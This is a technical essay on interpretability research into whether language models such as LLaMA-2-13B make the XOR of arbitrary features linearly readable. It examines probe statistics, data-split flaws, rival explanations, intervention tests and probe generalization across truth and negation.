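Pairs of features differ in how much evidence they give about RAX. The XOR of has_not and label is true when the city really is in the named country, whether or not the text denies it. Computing this first would help a model judge the negated statements. *Truth is Universal* (2024) gives another reason to expect this XOR to be linearly readable. In the models it covers, true and false statements separate along one direction when they are affirmative and along a different one when they are negated. A linear readout can combine these directions so that it rises with truth for affirmative statements and falls with truth for negated ones. This gives the XOR of truth and negation, as long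 as the readout can also cancel any constant gap between the two groups.

Marks relied most on has_alice⊕has_not, which has no natural interpretation. Shah objected in the comments that XORs with has_not specifically might be useful, since "not" reverses the meaning of what it applies to. A model could have learned to XOR has_not with every other feature and then use only some of the results. That would explain the finding without RAX holding for arbitrary pairs of features.

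Marks replied by pointing to a different pair of features, has_true and has_banana. He took random text generated by a LLaMA model and added "true" or "false", followed by "banana" or "shed". The XOR of these two features has no obvious use, but he again found an accurate probe for it. In another variant, he moved "Alice" or "Bob" to the end of the statement and read the activations over that token, and the probe was again accurate.

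### Fitting 2,400 examples in 5,120 dimensions

Marks's probes had 5,121 parameters, including the bias, and about 2,400 training examples. A probe with more parameters than training examples can generally fit any labels, even random ones, so its accuracy on those examples is not evidence that the model makes the XOR linearly readable.

Cover's theorem, from 1965, gives the exact numbers. Take N points in n dimensions in *general position*, which means that they have no special alignments, and label each one true or false at random. The probability that a linear classifier with a constant can fit all the labels equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most n heads. For n = 5,120:

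| Training examples | Chance that a linear probe can fit random labels exactly |
|---|---|
| 2,400 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 100%, to over 100 decimal places |
| 10,000 | 99.2% |
| 10,242 | 50% |
| 11,000 | less than one in a trillion |

The change comes when there are about twice as many examples as dimensions. Marks later repeated the test with 10,000 texts, which is still too few for a perfect fit to the training data to be informative.

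Cover's theorem requires points to be in general position, and adding dimensions doesn't by itself put them there. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that enough extra dimensions make almost any configuration of points linearly separable. That would explain a readable XOR in a vector of 5,120 entries, but a linear map from the toy network's activations into 5,120 dimensions leaves the four cases in a single plane, where XOR is still not linearly separable. The theorem also applies only to the points that the classifier was fitted to. A probe that fits 2,400 random labels perfectly will still be right about half the time on new texts.

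Accuracy on held-out texts is therefore the measure that matters, and it was nearly perfect in Marks's experiment. Low held-out accuracy is harder to interpret, because a probe with more parameters than training examples may fit accidental differences between the texts and miss a faint XOR direction that it would find with ten times as much data.

### Related statements on both sides of the split

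Held-out accuracy is trustworthy only if the held-out texts are independent of the training texts, which they weren't in Marks's data. In a control using a copy of the model with shuffled weights, some of his accuracies were below 50%, and commenters asked how a fitted probe could do worse than guessing.

They settled on the explanation that when a small, balanced dataset is split, the two parts are imbalanced in opposite directions. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false, and eight of them are randomly chosen for training. If five of the eight are true, a probe may learn to associate "India" with true, but the two held-out statements are then both false. A probe that gives the held-out statements whichever label was more common for India in training, and guesses when there is a tie, will be right only 28% of the time on average.

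In a balanced dataset like this one, the overlap can also raise an accuracy. The strongest link is between a statement and its negation, which name the same city and country. If one is in the training set and the other is held out, a probe that has memorized the first will tend to give the second the same answer. Whether this helps depends on whether the feature has the same value for both:

| Feature | Value for a statement and its negation | Effect of memorizing on held-out accuracy |
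|---|---|---|
| has_alice | same | raises it |
| has_not | opposite | lowers it |
| label | opposite | lowers it |
| has_alice⊕has_not | opposite | lowers it |
| has_alice⊕label | opposite | lowers it |
| has_not⊕label | same | raises it |

Memorizing lowers the probe's accuracy on has_alice⊕has_not, the most informative XOR in the cities data, so the flaw in the split can't explain the near-perfect accuracy there. The flaw could have raised accuracy on has_not⊕label, which was already the weakest test of RAX.

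Keeping each statement and its negation on the same side of the split removes this link. One commenter suggested drawing both sets from the full data with replacement, which stops them from tending to skew in opposite directions but lets some texts appear in both. Marks instead built the set of 10,000 texts, each ending in a likely or unlikely next token, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". He treated this run mainly as a check on the very low accuracies. He also noted that has_true did surprisingly badly and that the feature for likely and unlikely tokens was not clearly readable. The run adds little to the case for RAX because it lacks readable components.

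A control task can show how much a probe gains from memorizing. The researcher replaces the real labels with random ones, attached to some part of the text that recurs in the held-out set, and fits the same kind of probe again. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used a nonlinear probe, a two-layer MLP, to look for the answers to simple tasks in the activations of six models. On a task about the colours of objects, the correct answer was among the probe's top ten in 82 to 88% of cases. With the control labels, the figure was 88 to 99%, so the result with the real labels could have come from memorizing. For the cities data, a suitable control would give each pair of city and country a random label that the statement and its negation share. Any held-out accuracy clearly above 50% would then come from memorizing.

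### Features that are rarely true

Marks could balance the four combinations because he wrote the texts to a template. In ordinary text most features are rare, so a probe that has learned only OR can predict XOR with far more than 75% accuracy. If each feature is independently true of 5% of texts, its accuracy is 99.75%.

A random sample of such texts also has very few examples where both features are true, which is the only case where XOR differs from OR. Among 3,000 texts, both are true in about seven or eight. A held-out set of 600 has one or two on average and a 22% chance of having none, in which case OR and XOR are identical on the whole set.

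The researcher has to give equal weight to the four combinations of a and b, which brings OR back down to 75%. The common remedy for rare labels, giving equal weight to the true and false cases of the target feature, doesn't help here. OR is right on every text where the XOR is true and on 99.72% of those where it is false, so its balanced score is 99.86%, even higher than before. A random sample would need about 60,000 texts to include 150 held-out texts with both features true, the number Marks had for has_alice and has_not. Searching for texts with both features takes less work, provided the search doesn't favour a particular topic or style.

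### Attempts on other models

One commenter on Marks's post reported, with low confidence, a weaker result from an unnamed internal model. The texts were Amazon product reviews with the "Alice" or "Bob" prefix, and the features were the prefix and whether the review was positive. With 100,000 training examples, probes scored over 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the XOR, depending on the layer.

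The right baseline for this experiment is slightly below 75%, because sentiment was not perfectly readable. Suppose a probe reads the prefix without error and sentiment with 90% accuracy. Without an ab term, it can at best follow sentiment for one prefix, with 90% accuracy, and give a constant answer for the other, with 50% accuracy, which averages to 70%. If the model computed XOR from the same two readings, a probe could reach 90%. An accuracy of 75% at the best layer is much closer to 70% than to 90%, so it suggests at most a faint XOR signal.

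Another comment reported that a probe for XOR on Pythia-70m exceeded 75% accuracy only at the last layer and only at training step 16,000. Pythia-70m has 70 million parameters, six layers and 154 published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. That gives 924 combinations of layer and checkpoint, and a single success among many attempts could easily be luck. *geometry of truth*, a modified copy of Marks's code, adds support for other models and for Pythia's checkpoints so that researchers can follow RAX through training, but its description reports no accuracies.

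No replication on a language model appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work addresses other questions. Newgas offers an explanation for Marks's finding, but derives it from the toy network for pairwise ANDs. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, examined how much of the representation of truth lies along a single direction in 14 models from six architectural families. That work is relevant to truth and negation, which have a natural joint meaning, but not to pairs of unrelated features.

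The evidence for RAX in language models therefore comes mostly from Marks's work on one model and a handful of feature pairs. It is strong for those pairs but much weaker for arbitrary features. As Lee and colleagues note about linear representation in general, evidence that one feature has a linear representation does not justify the same claim about another.

Marks's tests may also have used features whose XORs are unusually likely to be linearly readable. A commenter predicted that models form XORs mainly from their most *salient* features, those whose directions show the most variation in the activations, and guessed that all of Marks's features were among the top 50 or so for his texts. Marks doubted that truth ranked that high, but said he would accept the claim if the cutoff were somewhat larger than 50. Most of his features depend on a single conspicuous word in otherwise similar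 texts.

A better test of the general claim would draw pairs at random from a long list of readable features, including faint ones. If 59 random pairs all had readable XORs, a researcher could say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the pairs on the list do. Hand-picked pairs don't support such an estimate, no matter how many of them have readable XORs.

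## Finding out whether an XOR was computed for use or as a by-product

Marks's near-perfect probe for has_alice⊕has_not shows that LLaMA-2-13B combines the two features, but it doesn't show that any later layer uses the result. The XOR could be a side effect of how the model processes each feature, or of a computation with some other purpose. The comments on Marks's post and several later papers offer competing explanations, which make different predictions about random networks, XORs of three features, and how removing the XOR affects the model's output.

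### The rival explanations

An XOR might become linearly readable by chance. A language model passes its activations through many nonlinear layers, and almost any nonlinear step that receives both features adds some term in their product, ab. In thousands of dimensions, some direction may then separate the XOR cases even though training did nothing to produce it. Marks considered this explanation and rejected it after an experiment with shuffled weights, but Hänni and colleagues think a version of it could explain his finding.

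A commenter on Marks's post proposed interference instead, meaning that the model writes a slightly differently when b is also true. Suppose several attention heads copy a to the final token and some of them also copy b. Each head's attention weights add up to 1, so attending to b leaves less weight for a. Neurons that respond to both features could have a similar effect. The commenter expected this kind of interference in any network that packs a lot of computation into few layers.

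For XOR to become readable this way, b must change the direction of a's vector. If b only shortened the vector by 20%, the four cases would still be the corners of a four-sided figure in a plane, and XOR would remain inseparable. The direction would change if two heads wrote a along different directions and b weakened only the second. The activations would then hold a copy of a that weakens when b is true, which, as shown earlier, makes XOR readable with large weights. If b weakens the copy by 20%, and the readings of a, its copy and b have independent noise of equal size, the noise in the XOR reading has a standard deviation about 13.5 times as large. For 99% accuracy, each reading's noise must have a standard deviation below about 0.016. With many such heads, XOR could be read despite more noise, because a probe can average over them.

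Marks gave most weight to a different explanation. The model may compute many useful features that each correlate with "a and b" more than their separate correlations with a and b would explain. None of them has to equal "a and b", since a probe can add up the weak signals. He was not satisfied with this, because near-perfect accuracy needs either many such features or a few with very little noise. As a rough estimate, suppose a and b are exactly readable and the other features have independent noise. If each feature shifts by 0.2 standard deviations when a and b are both true, 99% accuracy takes about 2,200 of them. If each shifts by 2 standard deviations, it takes about 22. It is hard to see why the model would have that many features, or a few with so little noise, for has_alice and has_not.

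An XOR may also be readable because it shares a circuit with other functions. In the network that Newgas trained on pairwise ANDs, the same neurons made every function of two features readable, including XOR. With such a circuit, the model would use some of these functions, and the others would be by-products.

The last explanation is that the model computes many combinations in advance. Another commenter argued that early layers might do this because they have little information about what a text will require, leaving later layers to pick the useful combinations. That commenter predicted that the XORs would disappear if training pushed the model towards sparsity, and that deleting them would harm in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Shah thought that some XORs, especially those with has_not, were there because they were useful, and that the rest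 were incidental.

| Explanation | Is the XOR readable in a random network? | Are XORs of three features readable? | Effect on the output of removing the XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixing | yes | much more faintly | no more than a random edit |
| Interference | not necessarily | more faintly | little, perhaps a slight improvement |
| Correlated useful features | no | only if other features correlate with the triple | some, because the edit damages the useful features |
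| Shared circuits | possibly | only if the circuits also combine triples | some, if later layers use the other combinations |
| Computation in advance | no | only if the model combines features repeatedly | clear, on texts where a later layer uses the XOR |

### Random and shuffled networks

To test random mixing, Marks shuffled the entries of each LLaMA-2-13B parameter along its last dimension. Unlike drawing new random weights, this erases what the model learned while keeping many of the weights' statistical properties. Probes could still read has_alice and has_not, because a given token still gets the same vector every time it appears, but they could not read whether a statement was true. The probe for has_alice⊕has_not did not exceed the 75% accuracy that a probe can get by computing OR, so Marks concluded that random mixing was not the explanation.

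A theorem by Hänni and colleagues seems to suggest that a linearly readable XOR can be a by-product. They consider a single layer of d ReLU neurons with no biases and input weights drawn from a normal distribution. With high probability, the AND of every pair of features has a linear readout with an error of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Combining the readout of a AND b with linear readouts of a and b gives a XOR b.

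The readout for "a and b" adds the outputs of neurons whose weights on a and b have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. Suppose the weights have standard deviation 1 and no other feature is true. If only a is true, both groups output about 0.40 on average, so the readout is about 0. If both a and b are true, neurons with matching signs output 0.80 on average, while neurons with opposite signs output 0.33 because their weights partly cancel before the ReLU. Dividing the readout by the difference between these averages scales it to 1 when both features are true.

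Members of the same team also tried this with 100 features and 100 neurons. They trained networks to make all pairwise ANDs or all pairwise XORs readable, then replaced the first layer with fixed random weights and trained only the readout. The errors were about as small as before the replacement. The researchers called the evidence weak because they had no clear standard for how small an error counted as success.

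The theorem assumes that only a few features are true at once. With s true features and d neurons, the typical error of this readout is roughly 3s/√d. For 10,000 neurons, the error is 0.09 when three features are true and 3 when a hundred are. An error of 3 makes the readout useless, because the quantity being read is either 0 or 1. A fitted readout would do better, but the interference would still grow with the number of true features.

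Another commenter found that the number of features strongly affects whether probes can read XORs from an untrained network. He passed random vectors of +1s and −1s through ten randomly initialized ReLU MLPs with skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output as the residual stream does. Probes could read the XORs when the input consisted of many copies of a much shorter vector, but not when every entry was a separate feature.

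A limit on linear readouts explains the difference. Suppose the features are independent and each is true half the time. If you add up the share of variance that the best linear readout explains for each feature and each XOR of two or more features, the total cannot exceed the number of activation entries. If 1,000 entries hold 1,000 perfectly readable features, linear readouts cannot explain any of the variance in the XORs. If the entries hold 20 features copied 50 times each, the features account for 20 of the total, which leaves 980 for XORs, including the 190 pairwise ones. The commenter thought transformers often store features redundantly, though maybe not to the extent needed.

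The shuffled model more likely failed because the features reach the final token too weakly than because it lacked room. A shortage of room is unlikely because Marks's statements follow a template, which means that few features vary from one text to the next. Llama's activation function is smooth, and a smooth function is nearly linear over short distances. If a and b each raise a neuron's input by 0.05 from zero, the output rises by about 0.025 for each, and by only about 0.00125 more when both are present. A probe could then read both features and still miss their XOR, especially with only 2,400 training examples. In the theorem, by contrast, every true feature arrives at full strength and nothing else moves the neuron's input away from the bend in the ReLU.

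Another objection from the comments is that a random network is the wrong comparison because it has not been trained. Training favours representations that support many different predictions with few further nonlinear steps, and these may well make all sorts of Boolean functions readable.

This objection seems right, but the shuffled model is still good evidence that the architecture and the token vectors are not enough to explain has_alice⊕has_not. It does not rule out the other four explanations, since interference, correlated features and shared circuits can all be by-products of training. The opposite result would not have settled the question either, because a trained model can use something that was already readable before training.

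### Which layer the XOR appears in

Measuring the XOR probe's accuracy at every layer could rule out some explanations. The commenter who objected to random networks predicted that accuracy would be lower before layer 14, the layer where Marks took his main measurements, because the model has had fewer layers in which to build a general representation. If the model computes XORs in advance, accuracy should be high in early layers. Marks sketched an extreme version of this, in which the first few layers compute XORs indiscriminately and later layers compute only what they need. He pointed out that this would not necessarily explain has_alice⊕label, because label is not a property of any single token and the model has to work it out first.

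High probe accuracy at a late layer doesn't show that the XOR arose there, since the residual stream carries earlier results forward. To find where it arose, one can compare the point where accuracy first rises with the point where both features first become readable at the same token. Competition between attention targets would create an ab term in the same attention step that brings in the features, while a circuit of MLP neurons would create it in the next MLP. Probing the residual stream between the attention and MLP parts of a layer could therefore distinguish these two mechanisms.

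### How strongly the activations vary with the XOR

Marks also looked at salience using *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component tracked has_not and the third tracked has_alice. Their XOR became visible only from about the sixth component.

All the by-product explanations predict that XORs will be less salient than the features themselves, but so does the explanation that the model computes XORs because they are useful. Shah argued that training gives more resources, such as larger weights, to features that reduce the loss more, and most XORs reduce it less than basic features do. This explanation doesn't require the model to record which features are basic and shrink the rest, as Marks had suggested it might.

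The XOR is not especially faint either. Of 5,120 possible components, the sixth is near the top, although templated texts have few other sources of variation to compete with it. A more direct measure is the *interaction vector*

Δ = μ₁₁ − μ₁₀ − μ₀₁ + μ₀₀,

where μ₁₀ is the average activation over texts where only a is true, and likewise for the others. If a and b each add a fixed vector, Δ is zero. Its length relative to the shift that a causes would show how large the interaction is. Sampling noise gives Δ some length even when there is no interaction, so the comparison needs the same calculation with shuffled labels. For interference, the commenter expected this separation to be small.

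In another experiment, Marks subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the other statements. Linear probes could no longer read has_not, but they could still read has_alice⊕has_not. For tight clusters, the fact that XOR stays readable follows from the original result, so it adds no evidence. XOR is readable after the subtraction whenever "Alice" shifts the activations in a different direction in negated statements than in the others, and it could not have been readable before the subtraction unless those directions differed.

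### XORs of three features

If the XORs are incidental, XORs of more features should be weaker. In the smooth-neuron example, the coefficient of ab is about 0.00125. If a third feature c also contributes 0.05, the coefficient of abc has a magnitude of about 0.000005. Shah expected this kind of decay. He also expected few triple XORs if usefulness explains the pairs, since triples are even less useful.

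Marks objected that has_true⊕has_banana is already useless, so usefulness cannot explain why a model would stop at pairs. If the model has learned to combine any readable features, it would need some way to distinguish a⊕b from an uncombined feature, or it would go on to combine a⊕b with c. This is a problem for the explanation that models compute XORs in advance, unless only a few early layers combine features. Dimension limits rule out perfect readouts for all the parities of more than 24 freely varying features in a model of this width, but they easily allow XORs of three features.

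The XOR of the three features in Marks's city statements, has_alice⊕has_not⊕label, is a poor test because the model has good reason to represent has_not⊕label as a basic feature. The triple would then be the XOR of just two features, has_not⊕label and has_alice. A clean test needs three features where no pair's XOR has a natural meaning.

### Removing the XOR and measuring the output

Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the XOR. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an intervention by Elazar and colleagues, who found a feature's direction with a linear probe, removed that direction from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

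Removing an XOR probe's direction can also change the values of a and b that later layers read. In the one-neuron circuit built earlier, the four cases are at (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, −2), and a probe with weights (1, 1, 1) computes XOR. Removing that direction moves "only b" from (0, 1, 0) to (−⅓, ⅔, −⅓). A later neuron that reads a from the first entry then gets −⅓ instead of 0, so the output may change even if no later layer uses the XOR.

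It is safer to subtract the interaction vector Δ only from the representations of texts where both features are true. In this example, Δ is (0, 0, −2), so (1, 1, −2) becomes (1, 1, 0). XOR can then no longer be read linearly, but a and b can still be read exactly. Subtracting a random vector of the same length from the same representations provides a control.

If the edit changes the output more than the control does, that would show that later layers use something in Δ, but not that they use XOR specifically. They might use "a and b", which depends on the same interaction, or other useful features that correlate with it. It would be evidence for XOR if the output were similar when both features are true and when neither is, but different when only one is true, and if the edit removed this pattern. A null result would not rule out that the model uses the XOR, since it may do so only on other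 kinds of text.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows how far a probe's direction can be from what a model uses. It breaks down the weights of a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse autoencoder features. It then ranks these features separately by how closely they align with the probe and by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features shared by both rankings flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Deleting an equal number found only in the probe ranking flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features, and mainly changed the probe's reading.

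Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the tokens covering the objects flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. A layer may therefore help compute an XOR even if a probe can't read the XOR from it. The paper also found the opposite in the final layer, where probes could read the count from these tokens but replacing their activations no longer affected the answer.

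Even when an XOR is highly salient, an intervention is still needed to test whether the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues warn that a direction may explain a large share of the variance, such as 80%, without the model using it, and they give the same warning about features that sparse autoencoders find.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, found the same problem in the connections between features. When features share dimensions, the weights between layers link some pairs that the task gives no reason to link. One of their definitions separates a real connection from interference by how much deleting it changes the loss. In a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, networks trained from different random starts had the same real connections but different interference. In a harder version, the two kinds of weights overlapped in size, so ignoring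 small weights was not enough to separate them.

Olah and colleagues present these results as preliminary, but both criteria could also apply to XORs. Removing an XOR that the model uses should raise the loss, and similar models trained from different initializations should represent that XOR with similar strength. The second criterion is weaker, because very salient features might produce strong by-product XORs in every model.

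### Readable quantities that the output does not use

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested whether a network uses the quantities that probes find in it, on a task with a known formula. They trained small transformers to find a digit of a number N written in base B, where D gives the digit's position counting from zero. The answer is

⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 137, B = 5 and D = 1, the quotient is 27.4, which rounds down to 27, and the answer is 2. The task does not involve XOR, but the intermediate quantities B^D, N/B^D and ⌊N/B^D⌋ also combine the inputs nonlinearly.

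Three ten-layer networks, trained from different random starts, averaged 99.83% accuracy on pairs of N and B held out from training. Linear probes could decode every quantity in the formula. At the token that holds D, a probe explained all the variance in B^D at the first layer and 96% of the variance in the two quotients two layers later. At the position that produces the second answer digit, a probe explained 94% of the variance in the final answer at the last layer. A linear regression on N, B and D themselves explained only 25% of the variance for B^D, 50% for the quotients and 33% for the answer. These results could be read as evidence that the network computes the formula step by step.

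Darade and Thorat also probed the same networks before training. Some intermediate quantities were nearly as readable then as after training, so an untrained transformer can make nonlinear combinations readable in this setting. Training closed 98% of the remaining gap for B^D at the first layer, but at most about a third of the gap for the quotients at D's token.

To see what the output uses, they first blocked the attention through which the answer positions read D's token. Blocking it at every layer reduced accuracy to 32%, while blocking only layers 4 to 9 (numbered from 0) left accuracy at 99.75%. Blocking layers 2 to 9 reduced it to 91%, and blocking layer 1 as well reduced it to 35%. The answer therefore depends mainly on what the network reads in the early layers, before the quotients are most readable. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because probes could already read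 the quotients fairly well in those layers.

The decisive test replaced the information instead of blocking it. Darade and Thorat ran the network on a source prompt and a donor prompt that differed in only one of the three inputs. They then repeated the source run, but replaced what the answer positions read through attention at D's token with the donor's version. If the answer depends on a quotient stored at that token, a donor with a different N should change the answer.

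| Input that differs in the donor | Answers that match the source | Answers that match the donor |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

Only D had any effect. B^D and the quotients were readable at that token, but the answer positions did not use them from there. A search for the most important attention routes gave a similar result. A reduced network with 28% of the possible links between token positions still got 93% of the answers right. In that network, N, B and D were mostly passed along separately and combined only at the answer positions.

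Darade and Thorat note that they did not work out how the answer positions combine the three inputs, so the network may compute a quotient there. The network is also small and was trained on a single task. Within those limits the evidence is strong, because the formula fixed the candidate quantities in advance and the substitution tested the exact route by which those quantities would have reached the answer.

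They also suggest how Marks's XORs could have been computed without being used. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position. If the model uses certain neurons to combine N, B and D at the answer positions, those neurons will also combine them at any other position that has received the same inputs, whether or not a later layer reads the result. In LLaMA-2-13B, neurons that combine "not" with other features at positions where the model uses the combination might also do so at a final full stop, where Marks took his readings.

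A similar substitution could test whether the model uses has_alice⊕has_not. A researcher would subtract the interaction vector only from what later tokens read at the full stop, then compare the model's next-word predictions with those made after a random edit of the same size. No one appears to have published such a test.

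## Judging whether a probe for one feature still works when another changes

Even if the model never uses a⊕b, a researcher who trains a probe for a may pick it up by accident. Suppose b is false in every training text. Then a and a⊕b have the same value on all of them, so the labels can't show which one the probe is reading. Once b is true, the two always disagree:

| | a | a⊕b |
|---|---|---|
| b false (training) | 0 | 0 |
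| b false (training) | 1 | 1 |
| b true (test) | 0 | 1 |
| b true (test) | 1 | 0 |

Marks raised this problem in his original exchange with Shah, before he had run any experiments. He argued that if language models generally made XORs readable, a probe trained on examples where b is false should score about 50% on examples where b is true. Probes usually do better than that, so he doubted that XORs were readable. After his experiments found that they were, he had to explain why probes work as well as they do.

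### How much of the margin survives

A fitted probe doesn't choose between a and a⊕b. It uses some of each, in proportions that depend on how strongly the activations vary with them. Let u, v and x be perpendicular directions of length 1 for a, b and a⊕b, with strengths α, β and γ:

h = αa·u + βb·v + γ(a⊕b)·x.

A *mean-difference probe* is the simplest kind to analyse. Its weights are the average activation vector when a is true minus the average when a is false. If b is false throughout training, the weights are αu + γx, which gives these readings:

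| | Reading when a is false | Reading when a is true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| b false | 0 | α² + γ² | α² + γ² |
| b true | γ² | α² | α² − γ² |

When b becomes true, the probe keeps a fraction

(α² − γ²)/(α² + γ²)

of its margin. A threshold halfway between the training readings is also halfway between the test readings, so it stays in the right place. The last column below assumes equal, normally distributed noise in every direction, at a level that gives 99% accuracy in training:

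| γ/α | Margin kept | Accuracy when b is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 79% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | −60% | 8% |

Marks's prediction of 50% accuracy assumes that the XOR is represented as strongly as the features. At γ = 0.3α, changing b reduces the accuracy of the probe for a only slightly. If the noise is low enough for a probe to read a⊕b with 99% accuracy, the probe for a makes almost no errors after b changes. Near-perfect XOR probes are therefore compatible with probes that transfer well, provided the XORs are represented more weakly than the features, as they were in Marks's data.

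Marks thought that faint XORs would still do some harm. If a is, say, twice as strong as a⊕b and the data form two tight clusters, the probe's weight on x is half its weight on u, because the widest-margin boundary is perpendicular to the line joining the clusters. The probe therefore still uses x, although Shah wondered whether it might ignore x almost entirely. Shah also suggested that the contribution from a might outweigh the reversed contribution from a⊕b, and the table shows that it does for any γ below α.

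Salience isn't quite the right quantity, though. A probe that takes noise into account divides the weight on each direction by the noise variance there. With noise of standard deviation σᵤ along u and σₓ along x, the fraction of the margin it keeps becomes

(α²/σᵤ² − γ²/σₓ²)/(α²/σᵤ² + γ²/σₓ²).

If γ = 0.3α but the XOR direction also has only 0.3 times as much noise, the margin disappears, so a weak XOR signal with very little noise can harm the probe as much as a strong one.

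The effects of several weak XORs can also add up. Suppose k features are all false throughout training and all true in the test, and the XOR of a with each of them has strength 0.3α. Counting only these pairwise XORs, the fraction kept is (1 − 0.09k)/(1 + 0.09k), which is 38% for five features and about zero for eleven. This matches Marks's observation that probes tend to get gradually worse as the test data move further from the training data.

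### When a readable XOR does no harm

The calculation above treats a⊕b as a feature with its own direction, but the loss of margin really depends on how b alters the effect of a. Let d₀ be the shift that a causes when b is false and d₁ the shift it causes when b is true. A mean-difference probe trained with b false keeps a fraction

d₀ · d₁ / |d₀|²

of its margin. The difference d₁ − d₀ is the interaction vector Δ. If Δ is perpendicular to d₀, the probe loses nothing, however large Δ is.

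A network can pass a transfer test in one direction and fail it in the other. One example is the one-neuron XOR circuit, which places "neither", "only b", "only a" and "both" at (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, −2). With b false, a shifts the activations by (1, 0, 0), and a probe with those weights still classifies a perfectly when b is true. Training with b true gives the weights (1, 0, −2). The training readings are 0 and 5, so the threshold is 2.5. With b false, the readings are 0 and 1, both below the threshold, so the probe always classifies a as false and scores 50%.

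Newgas gives another reason to expect probes to favour a. In the network trained on pairwise ANDs, the XOR readout needs larger weights than the readout for a. With Newgas's typical values, its sum of squared weights is about 12 times as large, so the usual penalty on squared weights pushes a probe towards a. (Newgas notes that a penalty on absolute sizes can reverse the preference in some versions of the network.)

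This comparison uses two complete readouts, but a probe trained only on inputs where b is false can mix them. The probe still transfers well in this network. When each input has exactly three true features, the weights of a mean-difference probe depend on how each neuron responds to a, and its average readings are the same whether b is true or false. The XOR can be read from these neurons, but Δ is on average perpendicular to the probe's weights.

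### Is this just spurious correlation?

Shah didn't think that readable XORs created a new kind of failure. He compared the problem to that of an agent trained on a grid game in which monsters are almost always present. The agent learns to collect shields, and it keeps collecting them in a test without monsters, where shields are useless. A probe can fail in a similar way when a feature that never varied in its training data changes in the test.

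Marks replied that the agent fails because collecting shields was correlated with a high score in training. If shields stopped being useful while the monsters stayed, the agent would no longer learn to value them. By contrast, a readable XOR can mislead a probe even when a is uncorrelated with every feature a researcher would think to check. Marks accepted that one could describe this as a spurious correlation between a and a⊕b, and Shah answered that he would describe it exactly that way. Marks was still bothered by the number of possible XORs, and he didn't see how anyone could control for correlations with arbitrary Boolean functions of unwanted features.

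Shah seems right about the kind of failure, and the numbers are less daunting than Marks feared, at least for features that the researcher can vary. If b is true in a share q of the training texts, independently of a, the mean-difference weights are

αu + γ(1 − 2q)x.

At q = ½, the XOR drops out. Smaller shares help less. With equal strengths and b true in 10% of texts, the gap is 1.8α² when b is false and only 0.2α² when b is true. For 20 unwanted features, the researcher can toss a separate coin in each text to decide whether each feature is true. In expectation, a is then uncorrelated with its XOR with any one or more of them, so the researcher doesn't have to handle a million combinations individually. This method doesn't help with features that nobody thought to vary.

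### Truth and negation

In Marks's city data, a probe for truth trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" also worked on those beginning with "Bob:". A probe trained on plain statements worked less well on negated ones. Both tests change one feature that was constant in training, so something about negation must make it harder for the probe to generalize.

*Truth is Universal* gives an explanation in terms of two directions. It approximates the activation vector of a statement as

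μ + τt_G + τp·t_P,

where μ is the average for statements of that topic and form, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G separates true from false in the same way for both forms, while t_P reverses under negation. The product τp is +1 when exactly one of "true" and "negated" holds, so t_P is the direction of an XOR.

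Changing a statement from false to true shifts its activations by 2(t_G + t_P) if the statement is plain and by 2(t_G − t_P) if it is negated. The inner product of these two shifts is 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²), whether or not t_G and t_P are perpendicular. A mean-difference probe trained on plain statements therefore ranks true negated statements above false ones if t_G is longer than t_P, and below them if t_P is longer.

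*Truth is Universal* reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect score is 1, chance is 0.5, and 0 means every true statement reads lower than every false one. On topics left out of training, at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, t_G scored close to 1 on both plain and negated statements, while t_P scored close to 1 on plain statements and close to 0 on negated ones. A direction trained only on plain statements about cities also worked on plain statements about scientific facts, but not on negated statements. Adding negated statements to the training data fixed this.

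There was also some interaction with topic. After both t_G and t_P were removed, true and false statements about cities could still be separated, but the direction that separated them failed on other topics. This interaction must be fairly weak, since the original direction transferred from one topic to another.

Those results come from a single layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models and found that whether a probe still works on negated statements depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes trained on plain city statements were nearly perfect on other plain statements from layer 4 onwards, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. In the middle layers, these probes worked on both.

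The balance between the two directions shifts accordingly. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of perpendicular directions, the margin of a probe trained on plain statements should reverse sign on negated statements at layer 7, at about 58% of its original size, and fall to about zero at layer 12. This fits the reversal Poulis and colleagues found in early layers and the failure *Truth is Universal* found at layer 12.

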